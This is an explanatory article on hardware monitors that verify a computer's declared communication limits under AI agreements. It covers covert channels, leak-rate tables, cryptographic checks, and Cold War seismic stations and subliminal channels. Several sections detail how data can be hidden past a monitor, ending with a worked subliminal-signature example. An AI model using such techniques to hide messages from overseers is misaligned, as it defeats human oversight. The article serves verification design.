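# Checking a computer's declared limits with monitoring hardware installed by a verifier

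## The problem and the proposal

Verification, in international agreements, is the process by which one party checks whether another is keeping its side. States have done this for decades with missiles, warheads and nuclear tests, using satellites, inspectors and sealed instruments. Since about 2020, a small research field has tried to extend verification to computers, mostly for use in agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), which developers train and run on large stocks of specialised chips. In one modest proposal from this field, the party that runs a computer, called the operator (or "Prover" in many sources), declares in advance a narrow, fixed way in which the machine will behave. This limit is called a declared restriction. A second party, the verifier, does not take the declaration on trust and attaches a simple device, the monitor, to check it.

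A count of missiles will still be roughly right the next day, but the use of a general-purpose computer can change at any time because it runs whatever program its operator loads. The same rack of chips can answer customers' questions in the afternoon and train a new AI model at night, and it looks the same doing either. An inspector who visits learns at best what is running at that moment, since the operator could have edited any record of earlier use and can load a different program later.

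Measuring from outside the machine is of limited help. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that even fine-grained data on power use do not reliably reveal what kind of work a data centre is doing, even when nobody is trying to hide it. Inspecting the chips themselves is also inadequate, because a leading chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and no known technique can image them without destroying the chip. A verifier who takes one chip apart still cannot prove that the next one is identical. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in 2026 that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

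### The 2025 proposal

The answer that concerns us takes up one paragraph in the report by Harack and colleagues, which runs to more than 160 pages. It has three steps:

1. The operator declares that a general-purpose computer "will only ever act in a strict and particular pattern". The example is a machine that sends messages at certain intervals, encrypts them with one specific key, and puts only certain kinds of content in them.
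2. The verifier installs "relatively simple hardware systems" that watch the computer and check that it keeps to the pattern.
3. The operator can verify the monitor in turn, and so knows what it is capable of. This is mutual verifiability.

The proposal includes no design, cost estimate or test, but its first step, the operator's declaration of limits, already makes checking much easier. Showing that something is not happening usually means searching every way it could happen, and on a general-purpose computer there are endless ways. With a declaration, the verifier can look for breaches of the stated limits instead. If the operator has promised at most one message an hour, a second message within the hour is a breach whatever it contains, and the verifier doesn't need to guess its purpose.

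It matters just as much that the device in the second step is simple. Some chips can't be fully inspected because their features are small and their designs are complex. A laboratory can reliably image single-layer chips with much larger features, so a simple device that both sides understand can monitor a complex one that neither could fully inspect. These simpler chips are slower, which would be a serious drawback for training AI but doesn't matter for comparing arrival times with a timetable. Their speed is more of a problem in a device that has to monitor all of a data centre's traffic.

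Harack and colleagues consider such controls somewhat easier to verify than controls on people, because the operator can disclose what each component does and the rules it follows. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) adds that human inspectors remember what they see, whereas both parties can read all of a program's code and confirm that it stores only what it needs. The report acknowledges the main weakness, that the operator may keep a second, secret computer.

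All these checks are made at the computer's boundary, where the monitor observes when messages enter or leave, how long they are, and which cable they use. Checking the internals would mean establishing which program is in memory and what the chips are doing with it, which would require the verifier to trust at least some part of the chips. With boundary checks, the computer itself can stay untrusted, and it can be an old model that wasn't designed for verification. This approach has a precedent in arms control. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States used purpose-built equipment to confirm that the missiles leaving a particular Soviet facility were of a permitted kind. However, the monitor can't detect anything that never reaches the boundary. A machine that sends one correct message an hour could run any other computation between messages. Boundary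 checks are therefore most useful when the harm comes from what leaves the computer, or when forbidden work would inevitably leave traces in the traffic.

### Transparency against security

A monitor is placed where all the messages pass, which is also an ideal place for spying. A device that records the time of each message could also store the message, transmit it by a hidden radio, or give an attacker a way into the computer. A monitor that can observe more therefore gives the verifier more assurance but also gives the operator more reason to worry.

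Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, and they cite historical cases to show that it can make an agreement fail. Inspectors who visit a military base to look at nuclear weapons may also learn about the base's vulnerabilities. Saddam Hussein obstructed the United Nations inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, and a main reason is that effective checks would have required collecting information on the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including trade secrets.

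The severity of the conflict depends on how sensitive the information is, how much the check reveals beyond what it needs to, and what the rival's intelligence services already know. A designer can change only the second. A check that demonstrated compliance and revealed nothing else might face no tradeoff at all. A monitor comes close if all it reports, once a day, is "pattern kept" or "pattern broken". The third step of the proposal is meant to let the operator confirm that the monitor reports nothing more, rather than take the verifier's word for it.

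To satisfy both sides, Harack and colleagues suggest that engineers from rival states build the equipment together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear verification, or that the designers publish everything and pay bounties to anyone who finds a flaw. They hold that existing technology is good enough for mutually verifiable systems, but someone still has to build them, and both parties must then keep watching for tampering. The equipment for the 1987 treaty was in development for years before the treaty was signed.

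The verifier may have secrets too. Harack gives the example of a test for whether an AI model knows how to make biological weapons. The test may contain dangerous knowledge, and an operator who saw the questions could train the model to pass. Checking messages against a timetable doesn't raise this problem, because both sides know the rule, but judging what a computation was for does.

### The cryptographic tools

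A verifier needs only a clock to check that messages leave on the hour, but needs cryptography to check which key encrypted them or what they contain. The cryptographic tools are standard, and toy versions fit in a few lines of code.

*Symmetric encryption* uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt a message. To send 417 under the key 395, the sender adds the digits pair by pair and drops any tens, which gives 702. The receiver subtracts the key in the same way and recovers 417.

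*Public-key encryption* uses two keys, one that the owner publishes and one that the owner keeps private. In a small example of the RSA scheme, the public key is 3 and the private key is 7, both used with the number 33. A sender encrypts 4 by computing 4³ = 64 and taking the remainder after division by 33, which is 31. The owner decrypts 31 by computing 31⁷ and taking the remainder again, which is 4. Anyone can factor 33 and work out the private key, so real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long. Because public-key methods are slow, two computers often use them only to agree on a symmetric key, and then switch to symmetric encryption.

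A *signature* uses the same method in reverse. The holder of the private key signs the number 5 by computing 5⁷ and taking the remainder, 14. Anyone can cube 14 and take the remainder to get 5, which shows that the key's holder made the signature. Machines can hold keys too, so a monitor can sign its reports to prevent the operator from forging them.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of any piece of data. The common function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

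A *hash commitment* uses such a fingerprint. The operator hashes Monday's log and gives the verifier the resulting 64 characters. In June the verifier asks for the log, hashes it and compares the two strings, which will differ if the operator has changed even a comma. If the log could contain only "yes" or "no", the verifier could hash both and see which one matched, so the operator adds random characters before hashing. Harack and colleagues point out that the operator can commit to a large amount of private data and the verifier can then choose a small fraction to open, which gives the verifier assurance about the rest.

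A commitment prevents an operator from changing the data later without detection, but the operator can commit to a false log as easily as to an accurate one. This is why there is interest in having a monitor compute the hashes from traffic it has observed directly.

### The covert adversary

Opening a small fraction of the records will sometimes miss a false one. Whether that matters depends on the kind of cheater the verifier expects. In 2007, the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell described the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat only if unlikely to be caught. A state that has signed an agreement and wants to keep its benefits is plausibly of this type. If *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the loss from being caught and *G* the expected gain, cheating is not worthwhile when *p* × *C* is greater than *G*.

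Suppose the operator has falsified one record in a hundred and the verifier opens 300 at random. The chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only one record in ten thousand is false, the chance falls to about 3%. But if the operator keeps that up for a hundred days, and the verifier opens 300 new records each day, the chance of catching at least one rises back to about 95%. A covert attacker is much easier to guard against than an open one, who can fail repeatedly and try again, because a covert attacker has to stay hidden every time. The verifier is deterred from cheating for the same reason, since the consequences would be severe if the operator found a transmitter inside the monitor.

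The model has two weaknesses. First, *G* may be so large that no penalty is enough, as when secretly continuing to develop AI while others pause would give a state a decisive lead. In that case *p* has to be close to certainty. Second, a hash mismatch does not prove cheating, because a stray particle flipping a bit in memory can also cause one. If honest faults are common, cheating can go unnoticed among them. The parties therefore need to know the normal error rate before they start, and to agree on what happens after an alarm.

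### Who wants such checks, and where the talks stand

Most of the demand for this kind of monitoring comes from people who want the option of slowing AI down. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that the United States and China lead a coalition whose members would cap the size of AI training runs. Verification is central to the proposal because the parties do not trust each other. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (Amodo, 2026) lists some claims that such tools might check, including that certain chips run finished models but do not train new ones. Amodo, a hardware firm with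 a commercial interest in verification, is building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia chips. Harack also sees ordinary commercial uses, such as a company proving to its customers that it does not copy their data.

Governments have not got nearly so far. US–China talks on AI safety grew out of the Beijing summit of May 2026, and the Asia Society warned in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* that disputes over access, verification and security could easily disrupt them. The Washington summit in September ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). It did produce a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one refers to "super intelligence"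 where the Chinese one refers to AI. Both promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits", which does not require either government to allow any checks. Ahead of the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides would also share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

At that summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Military AI is an awkward place to begin, because Harack and colleagues rate rules for AI-enabled weapons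 as the hardest of all to verify. They see only limited prospects for verifying such rules even after five years of serious effort, but expect rules for computation in data centres to become verifiable in that time. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Brookings, 2026) describes two wider forums that also met in the summer of 2026. One was a G7 meeting at Évian with AI executives at the leaders' table, and the other was the first session of a UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, open to all 193 member states. The most direct exchange on verification so far is between researchers. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by American, Chinese and other researchers, appeared five days after the Shenzhen meeting. It discusses how to turn the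 aims of AI governance into concrete, checkable claims. The researchers judge that the available mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take further research and testing, as well as engagement with the authorities on each side.

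## A computer that may send only scheduled, encrypted messages

Suppose an agreement forbids an operator from moving AI models out of a data centre. The site still has to report its temperatures, power use and faults to the operator's headquarters, and the operator does not want a rival state to read those reports. The operator therefore declares that a single server will do all the reporting, sending one encrypted 1,024-byte message every 60 seconds and nothing else. The declaration follows an example from Harack and colleagues, with numbers added. The verifier puts a monitor on the server's only cable to check that nothing except the reports leaves through it.

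### The rule as a test on each message

Every message has the same layout. It starts with a 12-byte header that contains the format, the sender's identity and, in the last two bytes, a field reserved for future use. The next 12 bytes are a nonce, a number that must be different for every message encrypted under the same key. Then come 984 bytes of encrypted readings and a 16-byte tag, a check value that nobody can compute without the key.

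A first draft of the rule might accept message number *n* if:

1. it arrives 60 × *n* seconds after the start, give or take half a second;
2. it is exactly 1,024 bytes long;
3. its header gives the declared format and sender;
4. the declared key encrypted it;
5. once decrypted, it contains 20 readings in a fixed order, each within a declared range.

The first three tests need only a clock, a byte counter and a few stored bytes to compare with the header. Between messages, the monitor has to remember only *n*. If the monitor is a network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable, it can report a breach but cannot stop the message. If the cable runs through the monitor, it can hold each message until the tests are complete and discard it if it fails. Tests 4 and 5 are harder because they involve the key.

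A server could pass all five tests and still send information that the verifier never agreed to, because the draft lets it choose the nonce, the contents of the spare field, and the exact sending time within a one-second window.

### What each freedom can carry

Unintended paths of this kind are called covert channels. The term comes from Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which examines how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program passing the data to its owner. In one of Lampson's examples, the owner has to receive a copy of the customer's bill, so the program can encode data in the amount. A strict format for bills cuts this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it is much harder. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel and used "covert" only for channels never meant to carry information, such as the program's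 load on the machine. Later writers use the term for any path that carries information against the rules.

If a sender using one of these paths can choose among *N* values that a receiver can tell apart, each choice carries log₂ *N* bits. A receiver who can time messages to the millisecond can distinguish 1,000 moments within the one-second window, so the timing of each message can carry about 10 bits. The server sends 1,440 messages a day, which makes about 14,400 bits a day.

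| What the sender can choose | Values per message | Bits per message | Bits per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send time | 1,000 | about 10 | about 14,400 |
| Nonce | 2⁹⁶ | 96 | 138,240 |
| Spare field | 65,536 | 16 | 23,040 |
| Encrypted readings and tag, if nobody checks key or content | 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ | 8,000 | 11,520,000 |

The first three rows add up to about 176,000 bits, or 22 kilobytes, a day. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 125,000 years. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only three messages, since three free nonces hold 288 bits, and someone who already has an encrypted copy of the model may need only the key. The verifier therefore has to decide which secrets matter before deciding how much leakage to tolerate.

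The US Department of Defense (1985) set general thresholds in *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of its criteria for trusted computer systems. It counted more than 100 bits per second as high, because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It considered less than 1 bit per second (86,400 bits a day) acceptable in most settings, and wanted systems to be able to audit any channel that might exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds (8,640 bits a day). The free nonce fails the 1-bit-per-second threshold, and the send time and the spare field both exceed the audit threshold. But a channel at exactly the audit threshold would release a 256-bit key in 43 minutes, so these thresholds are too generous if the secret is a key.

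All three freedoms can be removed. To remove the choice of send time, the monitor holds each message and releases it on the next tick of its own clock, so the message can leave at only one possible moment instead of 1,000. Tightening the tolerance works badly because capacity depends on the logarithm of the number of choices, so a window a hundred times narrower would still leave a third of the capacity. Random delays don't reduce the capacity to zero either. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can get information through reliably as long as the sender has some effect, however small, although the rate may be very low.

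The nonce only has to be different each time, so it can be the message number. The monitor can then compute the one correct value in advance and reject any other. The operator must change the key before the count restarts from zero, because repeating a nonce under the same key can expose the contents. The spare field is the simplest to handle, since the template can require it to be zero. Some protocols need values that outsiders can't predict, and for those the parties can agree on shared random numbers.

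Under the general principle that Lampson called masking, the customer, not the program, should determine everything that goes into the channels. Enforcing this can take substantial resources, so he also suggested a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage, limiting the channels' capacity.

That alternative is still needed for the readings, which are this server's equivalent of the bill. The template says that the seventh number is a temperature between 15 and 40 degrees, but the server decides whether to report 21.3 or 21.4. If it can in effect choose the last digit of each of the 20 readings, it can send about 95,700 bits a day to anyone who holds the key, more than through the send time and the spare field together. Rounding the readings reduces this, as does sending them less often: hourly reports would carry about 1,600 bits a day. To remove the channel completely,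 the readings would have to come from meters that the verifier also trusts.

### Which key encrypted the message

The figure in the last row of the table is about 66 times the other three combined, so a monitor that skipped tests 4 and 5 would leave by far the largest gap open. But a monitor cannot carry out test 4 with only the encrypted message. In the three-digit cipher used earlier, 702 was the encryption of 417 under the key 395. It is also the encryption of 101 under the key 601, and every other three-digit number has a key that encrypts it to 702. Practical ciphers have keys much shorter than their messages, so a wrong key will almost certainly produce nonsense, but there are far too many keys to try. Without the key, the monitor cannot distinguish data properly encrypted under one key from data encrypted under another, or from random bytes that nobody encrypted. A label in the header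 naming the key would not solve this, because the label would itself be an unverified declaration.

Harack and colleagues suggest hardware that could prove which key encrypted some data, but they leave it to future work. There are at least four ways to deal with the problem, and they differ mainly in how much they expose to the verifier.

**The monitor holds the key.** It decrypts each message, tests the readings, encrypts them again with the same key and the correct message number, and sends the result. The same key, nonce and readings always give the same output, so a correctly encrypted message comes out unchanged, and the server can influence the output only through the readings. This gives the verifier a great deal of control but puts both the readings and the key inside a device the verifier supplied. Anyone who extracted the key could read every report and forge new ones. The operator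 has to confirm by inspecting the device that it erases each message and reports only whether the message passed.

**The monitor encrypts the readings.** The server sends them unencrypted, and the monitor checks them against the template before encrypting them. Test 4 is then unnecessary, because the server never has the key. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, described a similar arrangement for a device that sits between a computer and a network. The part facing the computer was too large and complex to verify, yet it had to pass some addressing information around the encryption unit in readable form. Rushby put a small "censor" on this bypass to rigidly check whatever went through. He argued that a fairly simple censor could reduce the capacity for illicit messages to an acceptable level, and the censor's software was the only software in the design that had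 to be verified. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of separate hardware that encrypts everything leaving a chip. This would avoid the need to recognise the sensitive data but might slow some uses considerably.

The monitor still handles the readings unencrypted, so the verifier could learn them if the device had a hidden memory or transmitter. The operator can at least check that the device hides nothing in its output, by encrypting the same readings with a copy of the key and comparing the result byte for byte with what the monitor sent. This check works because the nonce is the message number, a choice that also protects the verifier from the server.

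**The operator reveals the key later.** At the start of each day, the operator gives the verifier a hash commitment to that day's key. The monitor stores the encrypted messages, which total only 1.5 megabytes a day. At the end of the month, the verifier chooses a few days at random and the operator reveals the keys for those days. The verifier then checks that each key matches its commitment and decrypts the messages correctly. The declaration should specify an encryption method that allows each encrypted message to be decrypted with only one key, because some common methods do not guarantee this.

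The monitor never holds a key or a readable report, but the verifier eventually reads everything sent on the chosen days unless a machine that both sides trust does the audit. More seriously, the check comes too late to stop a leak. If the verifier opens the messages from ten days a year, a breach confined to one day has about a 3% chance of discovery. That risk can deter a covert adversary who would need to cheat for months, but not one who needs to smuggle out a single key.

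**The operator proves compliance without revealing the key or the readings.** A zero-knowledge proof is data that convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here, the sender would prove that it knows a key matching the commitment and readings that fit the template, and that together they produce this exact encrypted message. *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (Grubbs, Arun and colleagues, 2022) applied such proofs to middleboxes, the devices that filter traffic on a network. In some configurations, the middlebox needed 2 to 5 milliseconds to check a proof, and the sender needed several seconds to make one. Some applications took tens of seconds, and the sender might have to store hundreds of megabytes. Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues called earlier work's performance impractical and built a faster system, Zombie, which does most of the proving in the idle time between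 requests.

Those delays are a problem for someone loading a web page but may not be for a server that sends one message a minute. Checking a whole day's proofs would take about seven seconds at the speeds Grubbs and colleagues report. The verifier also learns less than with any of the other methods. However, the software that checks a proof is much harder to inspect than a clock and a template, which weakens the argument for using a simple monitor. The proof is also a long string of data from the untrusted server, so the monitor should discard it after checking it and never send it on. Finally, a proof that a temperature is between 15 and 40 degrees does not show that the server reported the last digit honestly.

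For a server this slow, encrypting in the monitor looks like the best choice if the operator can accept a jointly inspected device that handles unencrypted reports. This method stops bad messages before they leave and needs no new cryptography. An operator who finds the reports too sensitive for that would have to choose between later audits, which are simple but cannot prevent a leak, and zero-knowledge proofs, which can stop a bad message but make the monitor more complicated.

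### What a monitor can enforce

These devices all assess a computer by what it has done so far. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which rules such a device can enforce. His monitor follows a system step by step and halts it if the next step would break the rule. It has no information about what the system will do later or might have done instead. A rule that such a monitor can enforce must therefore meet three conditions: whether a run of the system complies must depend on that run alone, a run that has broken the rule can't make up for it later, and every breach must show up after a finite number of steps.

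Computer scientists call rules that meet these conditions safety properties, such as "Never send two messages within 59 seconds." The rule "Answer every request eventually" is not a safety property, because an answer might still come no matter how long the wait has been.

"Let no secret out" fails the first condition because it is not a rule about single runs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit on any run. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the rule that the possible outputs must not depend on secrets. A second system always outputs the secret bit, which breaks the rule. Every run of the second system, such as one where the secret and the output are both 1, is also a possible run of the first, so a monitor that checks runs one at a time cannot accept the first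 system and reject the second. Clarkson and Schneider call a rule about the whole set of possible runs a hyperproperty.

A more elaborate monitor could compare runs with one another. According to *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021), such a monitor has to store the runs it has seen and keep checking the growing collection as new ones arrive. This makes it much more complex than a device that remembers one number. It would also miss much of what matters here, because the verifier can't return the reporting server to an earlier state, give it a different secret and see whether the messages change.

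The declared pattern avoids this difficulty. The rule is that *o*(*n*) = *f*(*n*), where *o*(*n*) is the time, length, header and nonce of message *n* as they appear outside the monitor, and *f* is fixed in advance and public. If every run follows the rule, any two runs have the same values for these features, whatever secrets the server held, so an outsider can learn nothing about the secrets from these features. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a condition of this kind, called observational determinism, which requires a system to appear deterministic to an observer without clearance. The parties compare runs once, when they agree on *f*, and the monitor only has to check messages one by one. Schneider observed that monitors said to prevent information flow all work this way, by enforcing a stricter rule that implies the one people want.

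The encrypted part varies from message to message, so the argument for that part depends on the strength of the cipher and holds only for people without the key. Headquarters has the key, so the readings can still carry information to it, and the verifier can only limit how much.

A stricter rule also restricts harmless messages. If a fire starts 20 seconds after a report, the server can't report it for another 40 seconds, and a fault description of 2,000 bytes has to be split across several messages. A rule that permits no communication would prevent every leak, but Lampson considered total isolation for his programs and called it "quite impractical". The proposal therefore suits computers whose work is already regular, and would work poorly on a machine that answers customers' questions as they arrive.

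Schneider's analysis also implies that several monitors working one after another together enforce all of their rules. The clock, the length check and the template check could therefore be three separate boxes, perhaps built by different parties, and each would be easier to inspect than one box that did everything.

A monitor can block a message that a server sends too early, but it can't make the server send a message or stop time from passing while it waits. Schneider concluded that no monitor of the type he studied can enforce a deadline in seconds, even though a deadline is a safety property. Basin, Jugé and colleagues refined his theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

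If the server misses a scheduled message, a monitor can send a dummy in its place. The dummy has to look like a real report to outsiders, so the monitor needs the key, which it has only in the first two schemes above. Without dummies, a missing message is itself a signal, although the verifier will notice it.

Cutting the connection after a breach can also leak information. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (2022) notes that an attacker may learn something from the fact that a system has stopped. If the monitor permanently shuts the link at the first bad message, the server can leak about 10 bits, once, by choosing which of the day's 1,440 minutes to send that message in. This leak is small, and the parties can avoid it by having the monitor keep sending dummy messages while it reports the breach to the verifier separately.

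### A working device from the 1990s

The US Naval Research Laboratory built something close to this monitor more than thirty years ago. In *An Experience Modeling Critical Requirements*, Payne, Moore and Mihelcic (1994) describe a family of devices that sit between a computer handling secrets and an open network. The devices encrypt the content of each message but leave its addressing information readable. The researchers wanted no sensitive information to reach the open side, but they judged that a rigorous argument for this would take more effort than it was worth, and used eight safety properties instead. These cover the key, the format of the readable part, the context in which a message may appear, the length of the message and of its readable part, the sending rate, the rate at which readable data may pass, and the order of messages.

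They then argued informally that the strictest version of the device would prevent all signalling. If the device encrypts every message completely, under a properly managed key, the sender can signal only by varying the length or rate of messages. Allowing only one length and one constant rate prevents both. The reporting server's declared pattern is essentially the same.

The device they built was much less strict. Its network had slow, noisy links and rigid performance requirements, so the team allowed messages of any length at any rate. The device still limited readable data by requiring *B* ≤ *I* + *B′T*, where *B* is the number of readable bits sent by time *T*, *B′* is the maximum number per second, and *I* is an initial allowance for starting up the system. To make up for the missing protections, the network encrypted everything a second time before it left the site. The reporting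 server is more likely to manage the strict version, since 1,024 bytes a minute is a tiny load for a modern connection.

Payne and colleagues formally proved that the software satisfied every property they had kept except the order of messages, for which they used informal methods. They did not have the resources to include the hardware in the formal argument. Changes to the interface had made one module less efficient and its proof harder to understand, and independent inspectors rejected it even though it had passed formal verification. The team found a more serious problem when they settled the details of the connection with the device's users. The communication protocol needed flows of information that were missing from the model, and so from the proofs, and at the time of writing the team had not yet analysed these flows for covert channels. A real reporting server would probably have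 the same problem, because headquarters will want to acknowledge messages and ask for lost ones to be resent. A server that can answer such a request has a choice that none of the five tests covers.

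## Sealed seismic stations for a nuclear test ban

A machine that accepts no requests avoids this problem. In the late 1970s, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, designed an unattended seismic station to operate on another state's soil, and required that it take no commands. *Evaluation of the Deployable Seismic Verification System* (Carr, 1993) lists the other requirements. The station had to run on its own power, intrude as little as possible on the host country and show evidence of any tampering. It also had to be so reliable that the host could not use a breakdown as cover for testing a bomb, whether or not the host had caused the breakdown.

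Seismic waves from a small underground explosion, or one muffled in a cavity, can disappear in the earth's natural noise before they reach a distant sensor. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989), verifying a complete test ban would take stations 100 to 1,000 kilometres apart. Monitoring a country as large as the Soviet Union at that spacing required stations inside its borders.

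The roles here are the reverse of those in the reporting server case. The verifier owns the machine that is supposed to send only one kind of message, and the host state has to make sure that it sends nothing else. This is the third step in the 2025 proposal, where the operator checks the monitor. Gustavus Simmons, Sandia's leading cryptographer, wrote in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) that the laboratory had worked on the problem for nearly two decades.

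The physical protection was fairly simple. Ross Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* (2020), a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, describes seismometers in a steel tube, which the installers lower into a drill hole and cover with concrete. The assembly is so solid that the seismometers would probably register any attempt to reach them. But the data still have to cross the host's territory, and a host that had just tested a bomb would want to replace the record with one that showed no explosion.

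### Who can read and who can forge

The obvious protection is to encrypt everything. The verifier can recognise a genuine message only if it contains something expected. In an example from *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985), the sender adds 16 zeros to a 48-bit message and encrypts all 64 bits together. The receiver decrypts them and looks for the zeros. A host without the key who makes up a 64-bit string has a 1 in 65,536 chance of producing one that passes. The host also can't cut the zeros off a genuine message and attach them to a false one, because the cipher mixes all the bits.

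This protects the verifier well, but the host sees only a stream of random-looking bits from a sealed foreign device. A host worried about spying could not accept that, because the bits might describe troop movements picked up by a hidden microphone instead of ground motion.

Simmons's alternative was authentication without secrecy, in which the receiver can detect a forgery and the host can still read everything. One way to attempt this is to send the readings unencrypted, followed by a short tag computed from the readings and a secret key. The host can read the data but can't check the tag, which might contain anything, so a leak is limited to the length of the tag instead of the whole message.

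To close that gap, the verifier can give the host the key after each exchange, so that the host can check that the last message contained only what it should. The verifier can't hand over the key earlier, because the host could then forge messages. Until the key arrives, the host has to trust the verifier, and Simmons warned that this might be an unacceptable risk if the message was very long. Like the later audits of the reporting server, this check can reveal a leak only after it has happened.

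Public-key signatures remove the delay. The station encrypts each message with its private key. The host already has the matching public key, so it can decrypt and check each message before forwarding it, but it can't forge one.

If the verifier has the station's secret key and shows other governments a record of an explosion, the host can reply that the verifier invented it. Public-key signatures don't help if the verifier's staff hold the private key. Anderson points out that a party could also disown a signed message by saying that the official responsible for it had defected. The designers therefore wanted the station to generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it, so that no official would ever have the private key.

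Simmons's 1988 solution chains two or more authentication channels, one from each party. Each party has to trust only the part it contributed, and forging a record undetected would require all of them to collude. The verifier can't fabricate a record of a banned test alone, because the record must also carry the host's authentication. The host can't discredit old records by publishing its key, because the other parties' channels still authenticate them. No part of the data is ever secret from any participant.

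| Design | Who can read the data | Who can forge it | Proof for a third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full encryption with a shared key | Verifier | Verifier | None |
| Readable data with a secret-key tag | Everyone, though only the verifier can check the tag | Verifier | None |
| Key released after each message | Everyone, after a delay | Verifier, and later the host for old messages | None |
| Signature, with the verifier holding the private key | Everyone | Verifier | Shows only that the host did not forge it |
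| Signature, with the key made inside the sealed station | Everyone | Nobody, if the seal holds | Good, if the third party trusts the station |
| Chained channels | Everyone | Only all the parties together | Good |

### Hidden bits in a genuine message

Reading every message before forwarding it does not fully protect a host, as Simmons discovered while working on a different arms control device. According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the United States was considering a way in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. In Anderson's account, trucks would move 100 missiles around the field at random, so that a Soviet first strike would have to destroy all 1,000 silos. A Soviet sensor in each silo would detect whether a missile was there, sign that single bit and send it to Moscow through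 an American facility.

The plan depended on sending only that one bit. Each extra bit about a missile's location could halve the number of silos it might be in, so ten bits would be enough to identify one silo among 1,024.

Klaus Schmeh adds in a ScienceBlogs post (2018) that the Soviets were to build the cryptographic part of each device. He says that experts had already approved the protocol when it reached Sandia, which was to help with the hardware. Simmons noticed that the Soviets could choose a signature method that let them encode extra information in the replies. The National Security Agency, which had helped develop the system, agreed that this would work in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice.

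The plan dates from the period of the SALT II treaty, which the two countries signed in 1979 to limit their long-range nuclear forces. One of Schmeh's readers doubted that the treaty required any cut in Minuteman missiles, and Schmeh wondered whether Simmons had confused the Minuteman with the newer MX. The United States never used the scheme. Simmons attributed this to its cost, not to the flaw.

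In the simplest version of the trick, every message has two encrypted forms, and both decrypt to the same text under the host's key. The host decrypts one, reads "no missile" and correctly concludes that the text hides nothing. The receiver knows how to produce both forms, so they learn one more bit from which one arrived. Simmons called this a subliminal channel because it operates in plain view, yet can be as hard to detect as the cipher is to break.

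In this version, the more bits the verifier hides in each message, the easier it is for the host to send false data. With 16 zeros and one form per message, a random guess passes one time in 65,536. Using two forms per message hides one bit and doubles that chance to one in 32,768. Hiding ten bits would take 1,024 forms per message, and one guess in 64 would then pass.

Newer signature schemes removed this cost. Simmons examined two in which a signed message was about three times as long as the message alone. One third was the message, one third provided the authentication, and the last third existed only because the signer had to choose a random number. That third could carry hidden data for free. Another cryptographer broke one of the schemes almost immediately, but the other, by Taher ElGamal, became the basis for later standards. Its central equation is

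*m* = *u* × *x* + *r* × *y* (mod *p* − 1)

where *m* is the message, *u* the private key and *r* the random number. The signature consists of *x*, which the signer computes from *r*, and *y*, which makes the equation true. "Mod" means that only the remainder after dividing by *p* − 1 counts. A dishonest device puts its secret in place of *r*.

As a toy example, let *p* be 23 and the private key 7, and let *x* be the remainder when 5*ʳ* is divided by 23. To sign the reading 10 and hide the number 9 in the signature, the device sets *r* to 9, which makes *x* equal to 11. It then sets *y* to 17, because 7 × 11 + 9 × 17 is 230, which leaves 10 when divided by 22. The signature (11, 17) passes the public test like any other. An accomplice who knows the private key can solve the same equation for *r*, the only unknown, and get 9.

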